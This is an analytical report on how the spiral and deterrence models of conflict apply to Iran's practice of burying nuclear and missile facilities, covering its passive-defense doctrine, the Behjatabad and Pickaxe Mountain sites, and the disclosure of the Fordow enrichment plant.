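# Spiral and Deterrence Readings of a Rival That Buries Its Facilities

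## The deterrence model, the spiral model and what burying a facility does

When a state moves an important facility deep underground or inside a mountain, its rivals must judge what the move means and how to respond. Political scientists have two standard models of how conflicts start, which lead to opposite advice about such a state. In the deterrence model, burial is a sign of aggressive aims, and rivals should respond firmly, with threats, sanctions, sabotage or strikes intended to make the state stop. In the spiral model, burial is a fearful response to threats. Firmness will only confirm that fear, so it is better to offer concessions, assurances or agreed limits that make the state feel safer. Most of the evidence comes from Iran, which has been putting parts of its nuclear program underground for more than twenty years.

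Satellite images can show that a site is being built without showing its purpose, as with an Iranian site that came to light in November 2026. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reported that Iran was building at Behjatabad, in central Iran, about 62 kilometers from both the nuclear complex at Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, near the enrichment plant at Natanz. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, used satellite images to date the first visible construction to December 2025 and a new road to January 2026. The images showed a tunnel on the eastern edge by April 2026 and later the beginnings of a security fence, but the analysts could not tell what the site was for. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought it might be a missile base because the tunnel entrances look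 like those at other Iranian sites, but he told Cook that it was too early to know.

Even if Lair is right, the policy argument remains unresolved. Iran can use missiles that are protected inside a mountain to retaliate after an attack or to fight a war it starts. An official who thinks Iran is aggressive will look at a photograph of the tunnel entrance and want pressure now, before the work is finished, while one who thinks Iran is afraid will look at the same photograph, notice that construction began six months after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and expect more pressure to lead to more tunnels.

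### Two models of how conflict starts

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out both models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). They attribute conflict to opposite mistakes about an adversary. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from making concessions to an aggressor, who takes them for weakness and demands more. The spiral model attributes conflict to threats against a state that is mainly afraid and responds with more hostility. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis called them the World War II model and the World War I model, after the cases that inspired them.

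The standard example for the deterrence model is the Munich conference of 1938. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer on the two models, gives the usual account. British prime minister Neville Chamberlain thought a compromise over the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, would satisfy Hitler, but Hitler concluded that Britain would not fight for its allies. The example for the spiral model is the naval race before 1914. Germany built up its fleet to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests. Britain responded by building more ships and forming closer ties to France, which left Germany worse off.

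Neither example fits its model as well as the textbooks suggest, and Jervis acknowledged this. He argued that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought sooner and on better terms, but they would still have fought, since both sides preferred war to the concessions that peace required. He was less sure about 1914, when Britain's leaders may have read German intentions correctly. Even if they were wrong, war might have happened without their error. The two cases therefore show how each mechanism works, but they are poor evidence of how often either one operates.

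Jervis thinks the two camps disagree less about theory than about the particular state they face. Someone who generally favors conciliation could agree that it fails against a Hitler, but dispute that the current rival is one. Jervis later applied this question to Iran. In *Psychology and Security* he assumed for the sake of argument that Iran wants nuclear weapons, which it denies, and asked why. Iran might want more influence in its region, which the United States has pledged to resist. Or it might want safety from American threats, which the United States could accept. If Iran wants safety, sanctions and threats are likely to strengthen its wish for a bomb, because it will see them as proof that America is a menace. But Jervis added that a country that initially seeks only security may grow more ambitious once it has the weapons.

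A long escalation can look like a spiral even when the spiral model does not explain it. Jervis gives the example of Japan and the United States in the 1930s. Tension rose year after year, the United States cut off oil in 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. But Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to accepting that dominance, so the escalation revealed a conflict that already existed. In Iran's case too, alternating digging and bombing is compatible with either model.

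### Two false expectations and four situations

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, restated the models for his students in a short memo on MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Jervis had written only of "deterrence", and Van Evera added "model" because the ideas under that heading amount to a model of how wars begin. The label can mislead, since deterrence theory in general does not assume that the adversary is bent on expansion.

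In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis describes deterrence as convincing another actor that the punishment it can expect for an act outweighs the value it expects from the act. Expected punishment is the severity of the punishment (S) multiplied by the probability that the threatener will inflict it (p), so the threat works when p × S is greater than the value of the act (V). All three are the target's own estimates, so a threat that seems overwhelming to the threatener can still fail.

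Van Evera reduces each model to a false expectation about what such threats, or their absence, will do. In the spiral model, a state punishes another to improve its behavior, but the other side becomes angry or frightened and widens its aims or grows more willing to use force. The first state decides that the punishment was too mild and punishes more harshly. In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession and expects better behavior in return. The other side believes that its threats extracted the concession, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the conceding state finally does stand firm, its rival may dismiss the warning, go too far and set off a war that neither had planned.

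Each model therefore recommends the policy that the other blames for war. A government that chooses wrongly pushes its rival toward the conduct it wanted to prevent. But the choice does not always matter that much. Van Evera lists four possible situations, using "sticks" and "carrots" for what this report calls firmness and conciliation.

| Situation | Effect of firmness | Effect of conciliation | What is at stake in the choice |
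|---|---|---|---|
| Either policy works | Better behavior | Better behavior | Little; the cheaper policy will do |
| Neither policy works | Worse behavior | Worse behavior | Little; both make matters worse |
| Only conciliation works | Worse behavior | Better behavior | A great deal; the spiral model applies |
| Only firmness works | Better behavior | Worse behavior | A great deal; the deterrence model applies |

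A rival that is both determined to build and badly frightened could keep digging whatever anyone offers or threatens. People who argue about a tunnel usually overlook this possibility and assume that the rival belongs in one of the last two rows. According to Van Evera, which row a rival belongs in depends on such things as whether it is an aggressor and knows that it is one.

### The security dilemma

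The spiral model rests on a problem that can arise even between states with no wish to harm each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states seldom have such an option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut any country off from its trade and colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain intended it to.

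The security dilemma and the spiral model are closely related, and writers often merge them. Van Evera distinguishes them in a companion memo, *Three Types of Spirals*. He reserves "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception and uses "security dilemma" for those driven by real competition over safety. The distinction matters for the remedy. Better information could calm two states that misread each other, but if one state's protection really does expose the other, both can understand the situation perfectly well and still be afraid.

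Burying a facility adds no means of attack, but it can make a rival less safe if that rival had been counting on being able to destroy what is now inside. Jervis noted that when others can no longer hurt a state, they have little they can threaten in order to restrain its behavior.

### What burial does

Burial's main physical effect is to limit damage. A bomb that explodes on the surface loses much of its force to the air and the top layer of ground, so an attacker needs a weapon that penetrates rock before exploding. Failing that, the attacker can collapse the entrances or cut the power supply, which may close the facility for a time without destroying it. In Jervis's calculation, burial lowers C, the cost of the punishment, when the punishment is the loss of the facility. It does not protect targets that remain above ground, such as Iran's refineries.

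Burial also hides activity. Satellites can pick up roads, fences, tunnel mouths and heaps of excavated rock, as they did at Behjatabad, but not the halls inside. Inspectors could see those halls if the state let them in. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency had still not seen the plant seventeen months later. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reported that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Such uncertainty shields a weapons program if there is one, but it also means that a state without one cannot prove this through what is visible from outside.

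Burial is slow and expensive. Crews have to cut, line and ventilate the halls and bring in power, and the builder pays for most of this before it gets any protection. The expense shows that a state cares a great deal about keeping the facility, but not whether it acts from fear or ambition, since either could justify the spending.

A state could want any of these effects for defense or for aggression, as the history of fortification shows. Jervis counted forts among the most clearly defensive things a state can build, since they cannot occupy anyone's territory, but he pointed out that aggressors build them too, to guard one frontier while they attack across another, or as insurance in case a war goes badly. "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests," he wrote. France built the Maginot Line to keep Germany out. Hitler built much the same kind of forts on his western border,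 and in 1936 his foreign minister explained that once the countries of Central Europe saw that France could no longer enter Germany, they would start to rethink their foreign policies.

### Enrichment, the GBU-57 and four sites

In the Iranian case, the buried facilities mostly hold equipment and material for enrichment, the process of raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Only about 7 atoms in every 1,000 of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. A centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms drift toward the wall and the gas nearer the center becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link many in chains. The same type of machine can make reactor fuel, at around 4 percent uranium-235, or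 bomb material, at around 90 percent, so an outsider who knew that a tunnel held centrifuges would still not know what they were for.

Uranium at 60 percent sounds as if it were two thirds of the way to a bomb. It is much closer than that, as a simplified count shows. Start with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and imagine that a plant removes only uranium-238:

- to reach 4 percent, it has to remove about 825 atoms;
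- to reach 60 percent, about 988;
- to reach 90 percent, about 992.

Real plants lose some uranium-235 during enrichment, but the proportions are roughly the same. Nearly all the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium reaches 60 percent, and a fairly small hall of centrifuges could do the rest. UN experts estimate that Iran has more than 970 pounds (440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to that level, according to Cook.

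The American weapon for reaching such halls is the GBU-57, a bomb of about 13,600 kilograms whose hardened steel case lets it bore into the ground before it explodes. The United States first used it in combat in June 2025, during the 12-day campaign that, according to Reuters, destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except the uninspected one at Isfahan.

Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan come up often in the Iranian record. Natanz is the country's largest known enrichment site, and the United States bombed it in 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026. Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Isfahan is a complex of fuel and centrifuge workshops with a tunnel network, where observers think Iran keeps much of its highly enriched uranium. Diplomats told Reuters that the uninspected plant is probably at Isfahan too.

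Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, is the newest of the four, and inspectors have never been inside. Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) described activity there in July 2026, while the other three sites showed little movement. By September, satellite images showed more construction than in any earlier year of the site's history, as Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found. It may also lie too deep for American bunker-buster bombs, according to Vujanovic (2026), in *What is Pickaxe Mountain?*

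## Iran's passive-defense doctrine

The tunnels at Iran's nuclear sites are part of a national policy of protecting the country from attack without weapons. Iran calls this passive defense, a term its English-language media often translate as "civil defense". The Armed Forces General Staff's *Executive By-law for Article 58 of the Permanent Provisions Law* (2018) officially defines it as unarmed measures that increase deterrence, reduce vulnerability, keep essential activities going, strengthen national resilience and make a crisis easier to manage when an enemy threatens or attacks.

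Putting deterrence first makes sense even though a concrete roof can't punish an attacker, because an attacker gains less from bombing a country whose power stations and missiles will still work afterward. In Jervis's formula, protection lowers V, the value the attacker expects from the attack, so a smaller threat of retaliation is enough to deter it.

### Lessons from two wars

During their war from 1980 to 1988, Iran and Iraq fired ballistic missiles at each other's cities. *Passive Defense Measures in Saving Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (Atashjameh, 2024) recounts that Iran had to get Scud-B missiles from Libya and North Korea to hit back. Sanctions restricted its purchases of other arms, and missiles became the center of its deterrent. Work on underground sites for them began in 1993, ten years before Iran had an organization for passive defense and before the United States invaded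 Iraq. The work followed an agreement with North Korea that produced as many as 18 bunkers.

The National Passive Defense Organization dates from October 2003, seven months after the invasion of Iraq. Nadimi (2018), in *Iran's Passive Defense Organization*, suggests that Iran feared it would be the next target, and adds that the organization relied on experience from the Iran-Iraq War in its early years. Iranian officials gave a similar account in statements that Savyon and Mansharof (2008) collected in *Iran in Preparations, Deployment to Withstand Possible Attack by West* for the Middle East Media Research Institute, which translates the region's press. Gholamreza Jalali, the organization's head, said that in 2003 Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had ordered passive-defense councils for all state facilities. Mohammad Ali Jafari, then commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC),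 a force separate from the regular army and charged with protecting the Islamic Republic, attributed the plan to "the new circumstances in which Iran has found itself since 2003".

Jalali thought American wars differed from the Iran-Iraq War in both weapons and purpose. By his count, smart bombs made up 15 percent of American munitions in the first war against Iraq and 85 percent in 2003, and he expected the United States to use only smart bombs in the next war. He also believed that the United States now fought to replace governments rather than occupy land.

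Jalali described a possible war in which American forces would stay out of reach and destroy Iran's infrastructure from the air and sea, leaving the government unable to provide basic services. Psychological warfare and local allies of the United States would then turn public discontent into an uprising. He pointed to the 2006 war in Lebanon, when Israel bombed bridges across the country. Two years after giving this account, he repeated the argument in *Mobilization and Passive Defense* (Jalali Farahani and Hashemi Fesharaki 2010), which held that an enemy would paralyze infrastructure to turn Iranians against the state.

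These statements fit the spiral model, because the officials had watched a much stronger enemy overthrow a neighboring government and wanted to survive a similar attack. But they were speaking in public to mobilize their own population, and an ambitious government would have told its citizens the same thing. Savyon and Mansharof note that Iran adopted passive defense alongside a military doctrine of preemptive attack, long-range missiles and guerrilla warfare. Jalali wanted to combine the two doctrines.

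### Who decides and who pays

The organization belongs to the Armed Forces General Staff, Iran's top military command. When Nadimi wrote, a committee chaired by the chief of the General Staff oversaw it. The committee's members included Jalali, the ministers of defense and interior, and the head of parliament's national security commission. Most of the organization's personnel came from the IRGC and the Basij, the IRGC's volunteer militia. Jalali, an IRGC brigadier general, answered only to the Supreme Leader and the chief of the General Staff, so civilian ministries had to carry out the rules his organization got approved.

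Nadimi dates Jalali's appointment to 2015, but Savyon and Mansharof had already identified him as head in 2008. He was still in office in October 2026, according to *Brigadier General Jalali* (2026), a report from Al-Alam, Iran's Arabic-language state broadcaster.

Parliament first put passive defense into law in 2005, in a clause that the General Staff proposed for a five-year development plan, and made it a permanent requirement in 2016. In between, in February 2011, Khamenei approved a general policy on the subject in 13 paragraphs, as *The Passive Defense from the Viewpoint of the Supreme Leader, Imam Khameneyi* records. The 2018 by-law set out a procedure for ministries, state companies, state banks and other public bodies:

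1. The organization issues criteria for ranking sites as vital, sensitive or important.
2. Each body ranks its own sites, including those still under construction or at the planning stage, and submits the ranking for approval.
3. It hires consultants whom the organization accepts, and they draw up a hardening plan.
4. Once the organization approves the plan, the body carries it out and pays for it.

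A site is vital if its loss would do irreparable damage to the country or disrupt normal life, and merely important if its loss would cause problems or disrupt life for part of the population. Few sizable facilities would fall below the second threshold.

The organization's budget is small because the owners of the sites pay. Nadimi puts it at $34 million for the most recent fiscal year and writes that the organization had no separate budget until about 2015. That is hard to reconcile with a statement by an Iranian parliamentarian, cited by Savyon and Mansharof, that passive defense had its own budget of 1,660 billion riyals, or roughly $175 million at the 2008 exchange rate. The larger sum may have been for the whole plan. Neither figure shows how much Iran has spent on tunnels, since most of that money would have come from the armed forces and the bodies that own the sites.

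The organization's legal powers have not always been enough to get its plans carried out. Major cyberattacks disrupted two Iranian banks, Sepah and Pasargad, in June 2025. In an interview that November, Jalali said that two large banks had shared a core platform with unresolved weaknesses. He said his organization had designed a safer model and obtained the money for it, but others were responsible for implementing it. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, reported the interview in *Iran passive defense chief says underground missile sites largely intact* (2025).

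### What the measures ask of a builder

Atashjameh takes the standard list of passive-defense measures from an American military manual and shows that Iran applies most of them to its missiles. The United States prescribes the same measures for its own forces, so using them is not evidence that a state has unusual aims.

Hardening means protecting a facility from bombs with concrete, steel or rock. Jalali spoke in 2007 of fortifying oil stores with steel. For the missile force, companies such as the IRGC's construction arm, Khatam al-Anbiya, have built tunnels and underground halls. An existing plant can be given thicker walls, but the decision to build under a mountain has to be made before the site is chosen. This is presumably why the by-law covers projects that are still being planned.

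Redundancy means having a second unit that can take over if the first fails, so the builder pays for capacity that may stand idle in peacetime. It applies to information as well as machinery. In 2007 *Sobh-e Sadeq*, a newspaper for the IRGC and the Basij, recommended storing important data on microfilm in case electromagnetic bombs erased the digital copies.

Dispersal means replacing one large facility with several smaller ones far enough apart that a single raid cannot destroy them all. This requires more land, roads, guards and power lines. Iran has plenty of land, much of it mountainous, and moves many of its missiles on trucks. In 2020 it also unveiled what it calls missile farms, where missiles are buried ready to launch, without the storage halls and crew quarters that would reveal an ordinary base.

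Protection against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards requires detectors, shelters and decontamination equipment. Bombing an enrichment plant could create such a hazard by releasing the uranium gas inside. The organization runs a radiation headquarters for the four provinces with nuclear sites, and the by-law requires public bodies to set up detection systems for such threats and hold drills.

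Recovery means getting a damaged facility running again. The builder has to store spare parts, decide in advance what to repair first and, in a tunnel complex, have a way to clear a blocked entrance. Recovery also takes people, and Jalali's plan in 2008 was for Basij members to fill in for employees who did not come to work during a war.

The American list also includes deception and camouflage. Iran has mounted a medium-range missile on an ordinary-looking commercial truck and painted support vehicles to look civilian. Concealment causes more trouble with other governments than any other measure because it hinders inspectors as well as attackers.

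### Everything from missile bases to schools

Nadimi lists finance, construction, industry, telecommunications, media, energy, food security, transport and defense among the sectors in the organization's remit. Jalali said in 2008 that Iran had, in the previous year, prepared 45,000 schools for a possible attack. The by-law requires universities, religious seminaries, the state broadcaster and the Red Crescent to teach the public about passive defense. After the June 2025 war, the organization published a booklet for households, the *Public Guide to Preparedness for Military Threats* (2025). Iran International's *Iran issues new civil defense shelter directive amid warnings of renewed war* reported that the armed forces had also announced a plan after the war that made government bodies responsible for building shelters. Jalali counted a proposed gas pipeline to Pakistan and India as passive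 defense too, because it would give those countries a stake in keeping Iran's energy installations intact.

Because the doctrine is so broad, an enrichment plant's hardening plan is poor evidence by itself of what the plant is for, though outsiders often draw conclusions from a single site. If refineries, banks and telephone networks all need such a plan, an enrichment plant will have one too, whether Iran wants reactor fuel or bombs.

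A facility may satisfy the by-law with concrete walls or a spare generator rather than a tunnel, and most of Iran's industry remains on the surface. In the November 2025 interview, Jalali said that missile and aerospace assets had received priority during twenty years of planning, and that early threat scenarios had led Iran to design its sensitive nuclear sites for "secure underground locations beneath mountains". A site's depth is therefore some evidence of Iran's priorities, but it also reflects practicality, since a refinery, unlike a hall of centrifuges, does not fit in a tunnel.

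### Jalali's account of the June 2025 war

Jalali claimed in the same interview that "almost all" of the missile infrastructure underground and inside mountains had survived the 12-day war, with only minor, repairable damage at some access points. He also said Iran had fully expected attacks on its nuclear facilities. Staff had removed stored chemicals, scaled back activity and held drills at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan beforehand, and tests after the strikes found no radioactive contamination.

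He was judging his own work. By his account, he had personally proposed the protected design for the nuclear sites, and his organization's standing depends on whether such designs succeed. He was also much vaguer about these sites than about the missiles. When asked about the American claim to have destroyed the nuclear sites, he said only that further details were classified. Tasnim's *Iran's N. Facilities Immune to All Threats* quotes him boasting before the war of "absolutely safe" facilities at Fordow and at Isfahan's uranium conversion plant, both of which the United States bombed in June 2025.

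Jalali's claim about the missiles has more support. *Missile towns symbol of Iran passive defense strength* (2025), from the Iranian news agency MNA, reports that in October 2025 he credited the tunnels, which Iranians call missile towns, with making Iran's strikes on Israel possible. Iran kept firing until the war ended, so much of the force must have survived. But a missile force can lose half its launchers and still fire every night, and Jalali had a strong incentive to announce the most favorable figure.

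In February 2026 Jalali said Iran's planning had pushed American and Israeli threats to a "deterrence" stage, in which its enemies had to weigh the consequences before acting, according to Iran International's *Passive defense chief says Iran prepared for any scenario*. On February 28 an attack killed Khamenei and several senior commanders. Passive defense had neither deterred the attack nor protected the country's leader, though the tunnels may have protected missiles. Israel had tracked its targets partly by hacking street cameras and Tehran's mobile network, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Gooya News' *A Smartwatch on the Passive-Defense Chief's Wrist* (2026). The Gooya article is about the ridicule Jalali received in October for wearing a smartwatch after years of telling officials with access to secrets not to use smartphones.

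Iran's commanders responded to both wars by calling for more passive defense. In October 2025 the chief of the General Staff declared passive defense in vital infrastructure a legal obligation and a strategic necessity, according to Press TV's *Passive defense a 'strategic necessity' after 12-day war with Israel* (2025). A directive in September 2026 set out programs for three scenarios: an end to the war, a ceasefire and full-scale war, according to Press TV's *Iran outlines 2026 civil defense plans for 3 scenarios, including full-scale war* (2026).

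### Work that is not defensive

Missiles are the clearest case of passive defense serving attack. In October 2026 Jalali listed the protection of missiles and drones first among the country's needs for stability, ahead of infrastructure and services for the public. Iran describes these weapons as a deterrent, but the tunnels protect them equally well for a first strike. Atashjameh lists eight Iranian missile operations from 2017 to April 2024, against targets in five countries. All eight took place at night, which Atashjameh counts as a passive-defense measure because darkness hides launchers from enemy surveillance.

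The organization has also worked abroad, and its mission includes offering services to other countries. Iranian leaders regard passive defense as part of their strategy of regional "resistance" to the United States and Israel. Nadimi reports that Jalali spoke in 2017 of close work with Syria, Iraq and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports. A bunker in Lebanon helps an Iranian ally fight Israel but does little to protect essential services in Iran.

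The organization has helped monitor the Iranian public. In 2011 the General Staff put it in charge of a new Cyber Defense Headquarters, after the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear equipment and protesters organized through social media. Its duties include coordinating surveillance of Iranians' online activity and, allegedly, attacking targets abroad. Jalali called for an Iranian cyber army in 2012, and in January 2018 he blamed the messaging app Telegram for protests against corruption. Nadimi's article argues for American sanctions on the organization, so he had reason to stress its monitoring of the public, but that monitoring follows from Jalali's theory of war. If the enemy plans to overthrow the government by making people discontented, officials can treat any discontented citizen as part of an attack.

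The European Union had already sanctioned the organization in July 2010, though for its building work. *Council Decision 2010/644/CFSP* (2010) describes it as responsible for choosing and building strategic facilities. According to Iran's statements, these included the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built without declaring it to the IAEA.

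## Why burial is read as a sign of aggressive aims

Fordow, the undeclared plant that led to the European sanctions, is the best evidence for the deterrence reading of burial. When the United States, Britain and France exposed the plant in September 2009, the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, told CNN that a peaceful program would have had "no reason to put it so deep underground" and no reason to keep it secret for so long. Gilmore (2009), in *Gates*, reported the interview for the American military's press service. Gates said elsewhere that he personally believed Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons, though it might not yet have formally decided to develop them.

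On June 22, 2025, just after the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio inferred Iran's aims from the depth of its facilities alone. When an interviewer asked whether the United States had intelligence that Iran's Supreme Leader had ordered a weapon, Rubio called the question irrelevant. "Why would you bury things in a mountain, 300 feet under the ground?" he asked, according to Fox News' *Secretary of State Marco Rubio spars with CBS 'Face the Nation' host*. The Daily Beast's *Marco Rubio Tenses Up Over Iran Weaponization Fact Check* pointed out that the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had testified three months earlier that Iran was not building a weapon.

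Neither man spelled out the whole argument, which has five steps:

1. A state with peaceful aims has cheaper ways to protect its program, such as open inspection or imported fuel.
2. A state that digs anyway is burying what it most expects others to object to.
3. Once the facility is safe from attack, the state can use the capability inside to coerce others.
4. Concessions would teach it that digging pays.
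5. Rivals should therefore threaten, and if need be strike, before the work is finished.

A skeptic can accept some of these steps without accepting the rest. For instance, they might agree that Iran dug Fordow to make bomb material and still doubt that bombing it would help.

### How Fordow came to light

Fordow lies on a military base about 20 kilometers north of Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies watched its construction for several years before their governments told the IAEA. On September 21, 2009, Iran wrote to the agency that it had decided to build a pilot plant to enrich uranium up to 5 percent, and cited its "sovereign right" to protect sensitive nuclear facilities through measures such as passive defense. The letter appears in the IAEA's November report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). The three governments briefed the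 agency on September 24 and announced the plant publicly the next day.

In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials told reporters that Iran had disclosed the Qom enrichment plant in writing only because it had learned that its secret was out. But the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, a set of prepared answers from the same month, answers the question of why Iran revealed the plant with "We do not know." The timing makes the officials' explanation plausible, but they were less certain than the briefing suggested.

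In a second letter, on October 28, Iran explained that it had set up reserve centers for various organizations as threats of attack grew. According to the letter, Natanz was among the threatened sites, so Iran's civilian Atomic Energy Organization asked the passive-defense organization for one of these centers to keep enrichment going after an attack. It received Fordow in the second half of 2007 and started building the plant then.

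The IAEA doubted these dates. Its satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several member states alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. The agency told Iran it still had questions about the plant's purpose, and asked to see the original drawings and speak to the project manager and designers.

The images alone could not prove Iran wrong. Iran's letter described Fordow as a center already "constructed and prepared" when the Atomic Energy Organization received it, so older tunnels were consistent with its account. Some evidence also supported a late start. An intelligence source told the news agency Inter Press Service (*POLITICS*, 2009) that the 2007 American intelligence estimate mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site, although the United States already had the tunnels under surveillance.

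### The archive that Israel seized

Documents that Israel took from Iran in early 2018 are much more damaging to Iran's account because they concern the purpose of the tunnels. *Summary of Report* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors pressure on Iran, describes them. They include a photograph of support buildings and diagrams of tunnels, both matching Fordow. The project, code-named Al Ghadir, belonged to the Amad Plan, Iran's program in the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. Construction began as early as 2002. The plant would have enriched Iran's low-enriched uranium to above 90 percent, producing enough for one or two weapons a year.

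If the documents are genuine, Fordow did not begin as a backup for Natanz. But they contain nothing about what happened to the plant after Iran reorganized the weapons program in 2003. In September 2009, American intelligence still judged that Iran had halted that program in 2003, and did not think the discovery of Fordow contradicted this.

FDD cites what inspectors saw at the plant in October 2009. One of the two centrifuge halls had piping suited to reactor fuel. In the other, Iranian workers were tearing out the pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium is fed into the centrifuges. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. Some inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting a line designed for weapon-grade uranium into one for reactor fuel. A weapon-grade line needs only a small feeding area because its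 containers must be small to prevent an accidental chain reaction, whereas a reactor-fuel line needs room for much larger tanks. FDD finds this explanation the most convincing but admits that some evidence contradicts it and that not everyone accepts it. In its public report, the IAEA said the plant matched the design information Iran had provided, but Iran had provided it that October, after the plant was exposed, so the match could not show what the earlier design had been.

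The archive is strong evidence that Iran began the site to make bombs. It is weaker evidence of aggressive aims, because Jervis's point that a frightened state may want the bomb for safety also applies to Iran in 2002.

### Whether a peaceful state has cheaper protection

Rubio has argued that Iran could run its reactors on imported fuel, as dozens of countries do. If Iran had wanted a peaceful program, he said, "the route has always been there," according to The Times of Israel's *Rubio*. The economics support his argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* describes Iran as spending billions of dollars to reproduce centrifuge technology that Europeans had left behind half a century earlier, and running it at 20 to 25 percent of the expected output. The paper suggests that national pride is a better explanation than cost.

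But this is an argument against enriching uranium at all, whether above or below ground. Once Iran had decided to enrich, it had a plant that others might bomb. Importing fuel would have removed the target but left Iran dependent on foreign suppliers, which a country under sanctions has some reason to worry about.

Open inspection would have cost Iran less than building inside a mountain, but it protects a plant only if the states threatening it are satisfied with what inspectors find. Inspectors made 31 unannounced visits to Natanz between March 2007 and November 2009. Their samples showed no enrichment above the declared limit of 5 percent, yet Iran still faced threats against the plant. Supporters of the deterrence reading can reply that Iran had not really tried openness. It was enriching in defiance of the Security Council, had not put into force the Additional Protocol, which gives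 inspectors wider access, and had refused for over a year to discuss evidence of possible weapons work. Nobody knows whether full cooperation would have made Natanz safe, so the claim that Iran had a cheaper alternative is plausible but unproven.

### What depth shows and what secrecy shows

A state's rivals threaten the facilities they object to. If Iran buried the facilities its rivals most disliked, it was also burying the ones they were most likely to bomb, so its choice of what to bury would look the same whether it had aggressive aims or feared attack. The Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, so Iran knew that others would object to any new enrichment plant, even one that made only reactor fuel.

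Gates treated depth and secrecy as a single piece of evidence, but they offer different protection. Depth makes a facility harder to bomb even when everyone knows where it is. Secrecy protects it from bombing only until someone finds it, but also keeps out inspectors, which a government must do if it wants to make bomb material. An official at the White House briefing said that Natanz would have been "a very unattractive approach" to a weapon because inspectors there would notice, a problem that a second plant they did not know about would solve.

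Secrecy is therefore the stronger evidence of the two. Nima Gerami and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment relied on it when the news broke, writing that the hidden plant showed Iran's program "does have a military dimension" (Gerami and Acton 2009). In their prepared answers, American officials were more cautious about the plant's location on a military base, because several intelligence sources indicated that the civilian Atomic Energy Organization was responsible for the plant.

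A state that expects an attack has reason to hide a reserve site too. The site's halls are easiest to destroy while crews are still digging and equipping them, and declaring the site would tell an attacker where they are. Anyone who advises striking before the work is finished gives the state another reason to stay silent until then. This could explain silence during construction, but not after enrichment had begun. Iran planned to open Fordow in 2011 and had brought in no uranium by October 2009, so the plant was exposed too early to show whether Iran would have declared it before using it.

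Whether Iran was already late depends on a reporting rule called Code 3.1. The 1976 version let states wait to report a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The IAEA found that this left inspectors too little time to prepare, and in the early 1990s it began asking states to report as soon as they decided to build. Iran agreed to this in February 2003, then announced in March 2007 that it was returning to the old rule. Its letter about Fordow was early under the old rule but about two years late under the new one, even by Iran's own dates. If Iran started work on Fordow before March 2007, as American officials maintained, it broke a rule it still accepted.

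The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the newer rule on its own. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, agreed and dismissed Iran's excuse that its parliament had never ratified the change, since parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either. Six months before the disclosure, the agency's lawyer had been more guarded, saying in *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (IAEA, 2009) that following the old rule was inconsistent with Iran's obligations but difficult to call a breach of the underlying Safeguards Agreement, because the agency had accepted the old rule for some 22 years. The law professor Dan Joyner went further, arguing that such arrangements might not be legally binding at all. Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, leaned toward treating them as binding but thought it debatable whether Iran had kept its agreement.

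The stronger legal argument is that Iran broke the rule on early reporting. But a late report would have broken it whether the plant was for bombs or fuel, so a breach would be weak evidence of Iran's aims. The timing is better evidence, because Iran abandoned the duty to report early only months before the date it gives for starting the plant, which suggests it meant to keep the work quiet.

Inspectors first visited Fordow on October 26 and 27, 2009. Iran let them into every area, and they took photographs and environmental samples. The plant then became subject to regular visits. It was still as deep as before, but Iran could no longer make bomb material there without a high risk that inspectors would notice.

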